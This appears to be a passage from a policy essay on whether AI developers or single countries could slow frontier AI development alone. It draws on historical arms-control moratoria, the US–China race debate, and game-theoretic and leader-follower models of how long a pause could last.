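Two developers could still begin without the third if it is far enough behind. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI were level and the next company was two months behind them. They could agree to slow down by up to two months in total before it caught up, but no further until it joined. Benefits reserved for participants, such as shared security research or access to jointly funded evaluators, would give the third company a reason to join sooner. At the end of 2026, Google is too close to Anthropic and OpenAI for them to leave it out for long.

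### Anthropic and OpenAI from September to November 2026

The exchange over embedded evaluators followed several of Osgood's rules. Amodei opened his September essay with a general statement of intent, that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He then committed Anthropic to a small step of its own and invited others to match it. Others can check this step because the evaluators can publish their findings. Altman accepted, but Constantin reports that he also said pacing had been a primary topic inside OpenAI in recent weeks, so OpenAI may already have been moving in that direction.

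Neither company had announced a schedule to keep to. Osgood would not have objected to a different kind of response from OpenAI, but OpenAI promised the same thing as Anthropic and delivered less. That gives Anthropic a reason to doubt OpenAI's next promise.

OpenAI's training pause in September could have been the next step in the series, but it began as a reaction to a security incident. A forced step is weak evidence of what a company will do by choice. thezvi makes a similar point about Anthropic, noting that circumstances have sometimes forced its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. OpenAI also announced no schedule for the pause and was slow to report its end.

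Anthropic took a larger and more expensive step in November by postponing its next training run, but it followed fewer of the rules. It did not announce the delay beforehand or make it easy to check. Amodei presented this and the company's other measures as experiments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, which fits GRIT because Osgood wanted steps to be reversible. However, Amodei directed his main proposals at lawmakers and did not say what Anthropic would do if OpenAI also delayed a run.

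Amodei could have made such an offer. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait before internal use, and he wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A GRIT offer would move from the shorter wait toward the longer one. Anthropic could promise to keep its 14-day wait for a year whatever other developers do, and to extend it to 30 days once METR confirmed that OpenAI and Google had begun waits of their own.

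OpenAI's answer of 30 November mostly proposed what everyone should do. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same. A company that did not mean this could say it just as easily.

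OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures is closer to a real step, because the figures are commercially sensitive. But it was probably not a response to Anthropic's delay, because Pachocki had proposed using perplexity on 22 November, eight days before Amodei's essay, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei welcomed the measure as a move towards a common yardstick, so both companies approve of at least one small step. Anthropic could respond by publishing its own figures, and each company could let METR repeat the other's measurements on the same text.

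## What happened when states gave up weapons or technologies alone

States have been giving things up alone for much longer than AI companies have, and in the older cases it is clear how their rivals responded. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR 2026) studied three such initiatives. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and then violated it. When the Soviet Union halted nuclear tests in 1985, the United States refused to join. When the United States announced cuts to its short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, the Soviet Union followed within days. UNIDIR notes that unilateral steps are more flexible than treaties, can begin quickly and may restart stalled negotiations, but usually come without agreed monitoring.

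### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. He extended the decision to toxins three months later. The army had destroyed its stockpile by 1973, and part of its main laboratory, Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer research centre.

The United States lost little militarily by giving up biological weapons. Nixon's advisers considered them slow, hard to control and dependent on the weather, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying in private that if anybody used germs against the United States, it would respond with nuclear weapons.

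The United States also had reason to keep biological weapons unpopular, because they are cheap enough for poorer countries to make. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that Nixon was trying to convince those countries that the weapons had little military use, although secret American trials had shown they could kill on a huge scale. It adds that he was being heavily criticized for spraying toxic herbicides in Vietnam.

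The Soviet Union at first wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it accepted a separate one for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans making or stockpiling these weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Soviet leaders signed it and then expanded their own programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

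Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union cheated. Some of its officials seem to have believed the United States was cheating too, since research on defences can look much like research on weapons. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by giving Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. The United States did not fully comply either. A Senate investigation found in 1975 that CIA staff had kept a small store of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order.

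The deception did the United States little military harm, because it had never planned to rely on biological weapons. The country would have lost far more if it had given up a weapon that could decide a war.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, said it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. The United States and Britain went ahead with the tests they were about to begin. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva. The Soviet Union, which had started testing again, stopped in early November, and none of the three tested for almost three years.

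Public fear of radioactive fallout pushed all three governments to stop testing, and each had recently collected the data it wanted. They monitored one another with seismographs and aircraft that sampled the air. These methods could detect a large explosion anywhere, but not a very small one underground or preparations for a test.

The commitments were weak by the end. Eisenhower had let the American one lapse at the end of 1959, promising only to give notice before testing. The Soviet Union had promised not to test unless a Western power did, and France, an American ally, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Khrushchev announced that his country would resume testing. It began on 1 September and set off more than 50 bombs in the next ten weeks, including the largest in history.

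A programme on that scale takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union had been getting ready while the talks continued. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but didn't resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. In March 1962, Kennedy complained that good scientists would not keep preparing for tests that might never take place. The United States had lost some of its ability to resume testing during the moratorium, while the Soviet Union had kept its ability and could choose when to resume.

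### The Soviet moratorium of 1985 to 1987

Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. He extended the halt several times, including after the Chernobyl reactor accident. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after almost 19 months.

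Gorbachev wanted to slow an arms race that his country could hardly afford, and hoped to win over the Western public. President Ronald Reagan's administration replied that the Soviet Union had rushed through its tests before stopping and that nobody could verify a ban. It also wanted to keep testing to develop new warheads and an X-ray laser for missile defence.

The objection about verification weakened in July 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismographs near the main Soviet test site by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. American scientists could then listen for Soviet explosions from inside the country. Reagan still didn't stop testing, so lack of verification was probably not his main reason for continuing.

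The moratorium had some effect on American politics. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests, though Congress dropped the measure that autumn, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, which helped them bring into force two older treaties limiting the size of tests. Those results took years and fell far short of what Gorbachev had asked for.

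### The moratoria of 1991 and 1992

Gorbachev tried again in October 1991 with a one-year halt to nuclear testing, which Russia kept up after the Soviet Union broke apart. France suspended its tests in April 1992. That September the US Congress voted for a nine-month moratorium, which President George H. W. Bush opposed, and in 1993 President Bill Clinton extended it. Britain had to stop as well, because it tested its bombs in Nevada.

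Cleobury (2024), in the RSIS commentary *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, defines a moratorium as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities and thinks moratoria can still be useful when treaties are out of reach. Cleobury credits the nuclear test moratorium of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council with preparing the way for negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because it showed that they would negotiate in good faith. However, the five stopped testing at different times. China kept testing until July 1996, two months before the treaty opened for signature, and France broke off its moratorium in 1995 to carry out six more tests.

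Gorbachev had made Reagan much the same offer in 1985. By 1991, however, the Cold War was ending, the United States had stopped making new warheads, and many members of Congress saw little reason to go on testing. When the United States later adopted its own moratorium, its weapons laboratories received billions of dollars a year for computer simulations and experiments to keep existing warheads reliable without test explosions. American leaders therefore had less to lose from stopping than Reagan had.

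The treaty has never entered into force, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Even so, none of the five is known to have set off a nuclear explosion in the 25 years after 1996. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had not signed the treaty, all set off nuclear explosions in that period.

### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads from around the world and destroy them. He also removed short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later.

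Bush had an urgent reason to act. Soviet hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the Soviet Union was breaking up with thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across several of its republics. A treaty could have taken years to negotiate. The American weapons had also lost most of their purpose, because many were in Germany to stop a Soviet invasion that nobody expected anymore. Both countries kept thousands of long-range weapons.

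NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons, the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals to date. The promises were not legally binding and nobody could verify them, so it is hard to know how fully each side complied. American officials have since accused Russia of failing to finish its cuts, and Russia still has many more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States.

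This exchange is the best example of a large unilateral step that a rival matched. It was much larger than the concessions Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged in 1963. But Gorbachev also wanted to bring these weapons back under central control, so he might have withdrawn many of them whatever Bush did.

### Anti-satellite missiles, 2022

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Such debris threatens every country's satellites, and the United States has more satellites than any other country.

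The United States gave up very little when it promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests. It had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite with a missile, it kept the missiles, and its promise did not cover tests that miss on purpose. A violation would be easy to detect, because radars in many countries can track the debris from a collision.

By late 2023, 37 countries had made the promise, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed it by 155 votes to 9. But nearly all the countries that joined had no such tests to give up. Only three other states, Russia, China and India, had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, and none of them joined. Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained.

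### Two civilian technologies

In March 1971, Congress stopped funding the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner. The American government had been paying for most of its development. Supporters warned that Britain and France, which were building Concorde, would take the market. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic booms and possible damage to the ozone layer. The government lost the roughly $1 billion it had already spent, and thousands of workers lost their jobs.

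Britain and France continued, as did the Soviet Union, which was already flying its Tupolev Tu-144. They gained little. Only the British and French national airlines bought Concorde, and it stopped flying in 2003. The Tu-144 carried passengers for seven months. Boeing sold the 747 instead, with great success. Although Congress had slowed only the United States, the country came out ahead because supersonic airliners were worth less than they cost to develop.

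The second case followed laboratory accidents with anthrax and other germs in summer 2014. In October the American government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread between mammals. It stopped around 20 projects and later exempted about half of them. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and began reviewing such experiments individually.

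Officials could easily check compliance among laboratories that depended on federal grants, but the pause did not cover work funded by others. No other major government is known to have imposed a similar pause, and virus research continued abroad. An earlier halt to some of this work reached further than a government can by controlling only its own grants. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers from several countries, including the leaders of the two laboratories at the centre of the controversy, stopped their own experiments for what became a year. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* observes that scientific communities have influence across borders, and that a few prestigious scientists can change the direction of a small field.

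### Why some rivals followed

| Case | What the state lost | What it could fall back on | How others could check | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Weapons of doubtful use | Nuclear weapons | Hardly at all | The Soviet Union signed a treaty and cheated |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Data from tests; readiness to resume | Existing arsenals | Seismographs and air samples, except for very small tests | Stopped for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed |
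| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985–87 | 19 months of testing | Existing arsenal | Seismographs, some of them near the test site | The United States kept testing |
| Nuclear tests, from 1991 | Tests of new warheads | Existing arsenals and, later, simulations | Seismographs | France and the United States stopped, and China continued until 1996 |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Weapons with little remaining purpose | Long-range nuclear weapons | Not reliably | The Soviet Union announced similar cuts in eight days |
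| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | One kind of test | The missiles themselves | Radar tracking of debris | Many allies joined, but Russia, China and India did not |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | About $1 billion and a possible market | Ordinary airliners | Easily | Continued and lost money |
| Virus experiments, 2014–17 | Some research | Other virus research | Easily for federal grants | Research abroad continued |

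When rivals followed a state's example and kept to it, they were usually giving up something that had little value to them either. The United States and the Soviet Union had both lost interest in nuclear artillery by 1991, and the United States stopped nuclear testing only when its own politicians wanted to.

A secure fallback seems to explain why a state is willing to stop first, but not why its rival follows. Nixon and Gorbachev could risk stopping first because their countries could still destroy any attacker. The United States had the same security in 1985, but it kept testing nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union paused its own tests.

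Visible compliance mattered more for whether restraint lasted than for whether rivals joined. The Soviet Union could break the biological weapons treaty for almost two decades because outsiders couldn't tell a weapons plant from a drug factory, whereas a large nuclear test would have been detected within a day. Governments can match a step they can't check if they were already willing to take it, as they did with short-range nuclear weapons. And visibility can't make an unwilling rival join, as when the United States kept testing after Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in 1985.

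The cases are too few to separate these influences. The United States and the Soviet Union account for most of them, and the end of the Cold War affected everything that happened in 1991. The events of that year may be better evidence of how a collapsing superpower behaves than of how unilateral restraint works.

### Which cases enter the record

States tend to give up what they value least, so the historical cases are not a fair sample of the decisions that AI developers face. Suppose states consider giving up 80 weapons of little value and 20 of great value, and they give up 40 of the first group and one of the second. Rivals follow 60 per cent of the time for minor weapons and 10 per cent for major ones. Across all 41 cases, rivals would follow about 59 per cent of the time, although the figure for a valuable weapon is only 10 per cent.

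AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects only cases in which somebody could expect to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Few of the state cases meet these criteria. Nixon saw little to gain from biological weapons, and Bush wanted to keep Soviet weapons out of dangerous hands. The supersonic airliner comes closer, because its noise would have disturbed people on the ground, but many opponents also doubted that it would make money.

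The record also understates how often states have shown restraint. In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, points out that people forget the weapons that states never built. When a state drops a technology because it is dangerous, later observers may assume that it would never have worked. His examples of restraint include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. He also notes that states dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. He has collected about 160 candidate cases but says that many need much more analysis.

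Some of Maas's historical cases will probably not hold up under closer scrutiny. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol engines, but electric cars also had poor batteries. He includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but many historians think firearms there were strictly controlled, not banned. In *No True Scotland*, he grants that recent societies similar to ours may teach us more, but argues against excluding a case just because it is old or obscure.

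### Whether the precedents apply to AI

Maas thinks history should make people less pessimistic about restraint, but not confident in it. He finds the record better than rational self-interest would predict. But in 2022 he judged that AI had little or none of what helped states hold back alone in the past: a long and uncertain path to the finished technology with no profitable products along the way, one institution in control, and public dislike. Companies have since earned tens of billions of dollars from models that are steps towards more powerful ones, which greatly strengthens his judgment about the first condition.

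Katja Grace, a researcher who founded AI Impacts, is more hopeful in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argues that people make real choices about technology and that economic pressure is weaker than most assume. Her examples include nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She allows that states may have held back from some weapons simply because they weren't useful.

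Grace's best example in support of a unilateral slowdown is human genetic modification. Countries barely pursue it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But any advantage would take a generation to appear, so a country that abstains has little reason to fear being overtaken soon, whereas an AI developer that falls behind may notice within months.

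Grace also argues that if advanced AI would ruin whoever built it, developers have no more reason to build it than any other useless machine, and would stop once they understood this. AI would then be like germ weapons, which Nixon could give up because he didn't want them. But the argument works only if rivals agree about the danger, and they don't.

AI Impacts has looked for cases of restraint where much more was at stake. It estimates that cooling the planet by geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet nobody has done it on a large scale, and opponents have stopped even small experiments. Its main doubt about this example is whether anybody could have kept the gains. It expects the value of AI to be easier to capture, because an AI company can charge its customers, while a country that cooled the planet would benefit everyone.

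Sceptics stress that AI differs from the weapons that states gave up. According to an analysis in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious level at which more stops being useful. In nearly every weapons case, the state's fallback depended on there being such a level. A nuclear power that stops testing can still deter an attack decades later, but if an AI developer stops training, its rivals may soon surpass its model. The analysis also notes that the destruction of two cities had shown the world what nuclear weapons do, and that governments may have to act on AI before any such demonstration.

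Compliance is also hard to verify. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026) argues that a pause is meaningless if nobody can detect cheating, and that frontier AI development, unlike a nuclear explosion, can go undetected. AI Impacts argues more narrowly that a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine. In this respect AI is more like biological weapons, which Soviet scientists could develop behind a civilian front, than nuclear tests. When OpenAI resumed training in October 2026, outsiders didn't learn of it for 22 days.

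The collapse of 1961 points to another problem that better detection would not solve. A developer can assemble chips, prepare data and plan a training run while still complying with a pause. If it then resumes without warning, rivals that let their teams disperse will need time to catch up. Rivals could protect themselves by staying ready to resume, but a pause delays AI development less if everyone spends it preparing to restart.

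A government also has less power over AI than it had over the airliner or the virus experiments, which it could stop by withholding its own money. Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so a government would have to pass a law or issue an order it could defend in court. The companies it restricted would lose far more than Boeing did.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* treats the whole nuclear precedent as a warning, because a nonproliferation treaty failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. But Maas's count of abandoned programmes suggests that most countries that considered the bomb decided against it. Whether the spread or the restraint matters more depends on how many developers it would take to cause a disaster. AI Impacts notes that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, while a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole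 world. If so, AI developers would need a better record of restraint than countries had with nuclear weapons.

The precedents fit AI best where a developer gives up something narrow that earns it little. A company that trains its models to refuse help with biological weapons loses few customers and keeps nearly all of its product. Outsiders can check a public model by trying to get that help from it, and rivals have their own reasons not to supply terrorists. Such a promise shares most of the features that made the 1991 cuts work. A long training pause fits the precedents less well because the developer would have to give up what it values most.

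## One country slowing AI alone

A government can bind all its developers at once and restrict the physical inputs they need. Frontier training requires huge numbers of specialised chips and data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. Officials can license, count or cap these far more easily than they can supervise research ideas.

A government can also slow its rival, which a company can hardly do. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the United States came to support companies pursuing AGI while trying to hold China back.

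A frontier developer would struggle to move abroad quickly to escape a national limit, though its researchers could move more easily than its data centres. Few places have enough spare electricity for the data centres, and the US government could refuse to export chips to a country that took the developer in.

The larger difference is military, because a country that falls behind may fear attack or domination, while a company loses money. Some strategists think a country could slow down safely if it threatened to sabotage or bomb the data centres of a rival that raced on. *Against racing to AGI* grants that such threats might buy time, but warns that they could lead to nuclear war and would not stop algorithms from improving.

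### The argument about China

The Trump administration wrote in its 2025 AI Action Plan that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". A year earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. According to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*, President Trump still says the country cannot afford to lose and has called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy".

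Roussel and colleagues report that a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made the same case against a ban on superintelligence. He warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

Amodei takes the danger of AI much more seriously than Trump does, but also wants democracies to stay ahead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A country could assign 10 million of them to military strategy, 10 million to making drones and 10 million to weapons research. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He also cares which governments lead because he fears that AI could make dictatorship permanent.

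On this view, the United States can slow down only as far as its lead allows, so it should protect that lead. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would suddenly matter so little.

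Amodei's comparison also assumes a three-year gap, but a badly judged American slowdown might put China only a few months ahead. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that AI may give a decisive advantage only to a country many steps ahead of its rivals, and that those rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it got that far. Amodei's defenders can answer that a few months might be enough once AI does most AI research, because each month would then bring much more progress.

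### Whether China would keep its pace

The argument also assumes that China would advance just as fast without the United States ahead of it. That is doubtful if Chinese developers depend on following American ones. In that case, ChinaTalk argues, how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on what it restricts.

A limit on computing power would shorten the lead, but by less than the size of the cut suggests, because each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. If that is right, American developers that gave up half of their computing power would lose about four to seven months.

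Requiring American developers to hold back finished models for longer might not reduce the American lead at all. If following the United States saves Chinese developers six months, keeping each American model private for an extra six months would roughly cancel that gain. But ChinaTalk does not count this as slowing AI, since capabilities would keep growing inside the American companies.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power, not a few months of research. As AI improves, more computing power means more AI researchers and more AI workers in the economy or the armed forces. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips when the United States can't. If three American companies each had a third of the country's computing power, a pooled Chinese programme would have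 a third as much as each company, rather than a ninth as much as a pooled American one.

Nobody has measured how much of a typical Chinese release depends on American models. The essay *America First* proposes this measurement because a high figure would mean the United States could slow the frontier alone almost as effectively as through a global agreement, and much faster. The essay describes this as speculation.

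China also has its own reasons for caution, since a ruling party that depends on control has little to gain from an AI nobody can control. In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of frontier AI and began to require security assessments of many public chatbots. However, those rules deal mostly with what chatbots tell people, and a government that is cautious about political speech may not be cautious about training more powerful models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in 2025 that neither public statements nor the evidence on investment showed that China was racing towards AGI. Alibaba's roadmap is some evidence to the contrary, at least for one company.

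An American slowdown might also lead to talks, as Lifland hopes. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country sees another's defensive measures as aggressive and responds in kind. A visible American limit on AI development could weaken that cycle.

Alberto reports that China reacted with hostility to Amodei's September proposal, but that reaction was a poor test of whether China would reciprocate if the United States slowed down. Amodei wanted democracies to slow down while also denying chips to their adversaries, so Beijing had good reason to see the plan as containment. China might take American restraint more seriously if the United States offered to relax some chip controls in return for verified limits. But relaxing them would make it riskier for the United States to slow down alone, because the controls help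 hold back China's AI development.

### A model of a leader and a follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long a leading country can pause before a follower overtakes it. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning whatever it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If a is the speed of the follower's own research, δ the monthly share and G the gap when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

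ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ months.

Diffusion shrinks as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn from the leader. If diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress at the start, a leader that is six months ahead can therefore stop for about 12 months before the follower catches up. In this simple version, the follower closes 69 per cent of the gap in the first six months. Officials who saw the gap shrink that fast might well end the pause long before they had to.

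Gan took the 12 months and the six-month lead as inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example, then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. If the follower kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in six months. So how much China copies, which is disputed, also determines whether a lone American pause could last six months or a year.

The model also tracks safety over an 18-month period of fast progress, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader goes through this period at full speed, it has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which Gan treats as the upper end of a range. Part of the danger comes from using powerful systems and part from each new step. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level to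 36 per cent of what it would have been. The follower learns half as fast, so a year of its research cuts its own danger only to about 60 per cent.

A pausing leader moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety. In the model, this roughly doubles how fast the leader learns. After a year, the danger at each later level is about 11 per cent of what it was originally. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world while the follower keeps racing.

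| What the leader does | If the first country to finish makes the other's AI safe too | If both countries carry on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Never pauses, but puts 5% of computing power into capabilities and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
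| Slows whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Makes its researchers use older models | 87% | 97% |

The figures in the first column support a lone pause, provided the leader spends it on safety. A 12-month pause by both countries would reduce the risk to 27 per cent, hardly better than the 29 per cent the leader would achieve alone. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, since a 24-month joint pause would reduce the risk to 7 per cent. The United States could therefore pause first and negotiate during the pause, though China would have reason to delay the talks as the American lead ran out.

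Nearly all of this benefit depends on the first column's assumption that the winner somehow ends the danger from the loser's AI. Without that assumption, a lone pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent, because the follower still builds a dangerous system. If the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety, the risk falls to 47 per cent. A country that slows alone would therefore benefit from publishing its safety research so that even its rival can use it.

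The rules in the last two rows both increase the danger to the world, even though they reduce the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe. That chance falls from 75 per cent to 65 per cent under the ceiling and 68 per cent under the older-models rule. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and so let the follower catch up at that stage. The older-models rule resembles the 60-to-90-day wait before internal use that Amodei wants the law to require, though his wait may be shorter than the lag in the model.

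A leader that slows steadily instead of stopping only has to advance as fast as the follower's own research would at the same level of capability to stay ahead. In Gan's main case, that is 13 per cent of the leader's full speed, which takes less than 1 per cent of its computing power. But the lead then shrinks almost to nothing, which leaves no time to respond to a surprise.

The United States could lengthen the pause by tightening its security and chip controls. Halving diffusion would extend the limit from 12 months to about 15, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would extend it to 13.5. In this model, small cuts of equal percentage to either one gain about the same time, so protecting secrets deserves as much attention as Chhabra gives to chips.

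### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In the main example, Gan assumes that a government would rather race than wait while its rival advances. But a race in the model carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, and at that risk the leader would rather wait, at least until about six months of safety research had made racing less dangerous. Roussel and colleagues use four quantities to work out how bad a catastrophe must look to a government before it would pause. The capability gap, Δ, is the front-runner's lead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. σ is the uncertainty about how to build superintelligence. The cost of losing control, C, compares a catastrophe with the benefit of a safe win, so C = 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as the win is good.

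A racing state's AI is safe with probability s, which is 0.85, and a pausing state's AI is always safe. Racing against a state that pauses improves the odds of winning by a factor of e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. If q is the rival's chance of winning when both states do the same thing, a state should pause once C is above

- W(1 − e^−B)q/(1 − s) − 1, if the rival is pausing
- sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1, if the rival is racing.

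The table gives new calculations from these formulas for W = 1 and σ = 0.1, one of the cases Roussel and colleagues plot.

| Capability gap, Δ | Leader's chance of winning if both race | C at which the leader joins a pause | C at which the leader pauses alone | C at which the follower joins a pause | C at which the follower pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
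| 0.1 | 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Any | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When neither state is ahead, each will join a pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, but will pause alone only if it thinks the ratio is at least 8.9. A lead makes the leader much more willing to pause alone and the follower less willing to join a pause. With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and a catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good (C = 2), the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome the paper calls Subversion.

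The leader still gains by its own standards in that case. Its chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 6 per cent, because only a win by the follower is now dangerous. This gives a country with a clear lead a purely selfish reason to slow down alone.

However, a state that "pauses" in this model keeps a good chance of building superintelligence first, so it is still developing AI, only more carefully. A state that stopped for long enough would certainly lose to a rival that kept racing. The risk would stay at 15 per cent and, with W = 1, no value of C would justify stopping alone. The model therefore supports a slowdown that fits within the state's lead, but not an open-ended halt.

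The people who decide also have to believe that C is high. A president who calls the warnings a conspiracy presumably thinks C is close to zero, and the model then predicts that he will race unless he both has a commanding lead and expects the other side to pause.

### Testing a decision matrix

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* by revising the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In their version, if both countries race, each gets 1 instead of 2, because a race is so dangerous. A country that races alone gets 3 instead of 4, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. If neither races, each gets 5 instead of 3, because cooperation and perhaps deterrence would reduce the danger further. The revised payoffs are below, with the first country's payoff listed first.

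| | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country refrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Country races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival refrains with probability p, refraining is worth 5p and racing is worth 1 + 2p, so refraining is better when p is above one third. Before the last step raised the value of both countries refraining from 3 to 5, refraining was never the better choice. The case against racing in the matrix therefore depends on the benefits of cooperation, which a country can't secure alone.

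The paper's main reply is that a country's own choice affects the chance that its rival refrains. Suppose the rival would refrain 10 per cent of the time if the country raced. Racing then has an expected payoff of 1.2, and refraining is better if it raises the rival's chance of refraining above 24 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the country's choice to have a substantial effect on the rival's, but do not estimate it. They also caution that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers, and the order alone can't determine how likely the rival must be to refrain too.

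The 0 for refraining alone is the most doubtful payoff in their matrix, and it is the same in all four versions. They do not claim it is certain, and they leave open whether a country should race against a rival that is sure to race. In the first column of Gan's table, the world is much safer if the leader pauses alone for a year than if both race. If refraining alone were worth 2 instead of 0, a country would do better to refrain whatever its rival did. But for a country that stopped permanently and let a hostile rival dominate it, 0 might be too high.

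### Italy's block on ChatGPT

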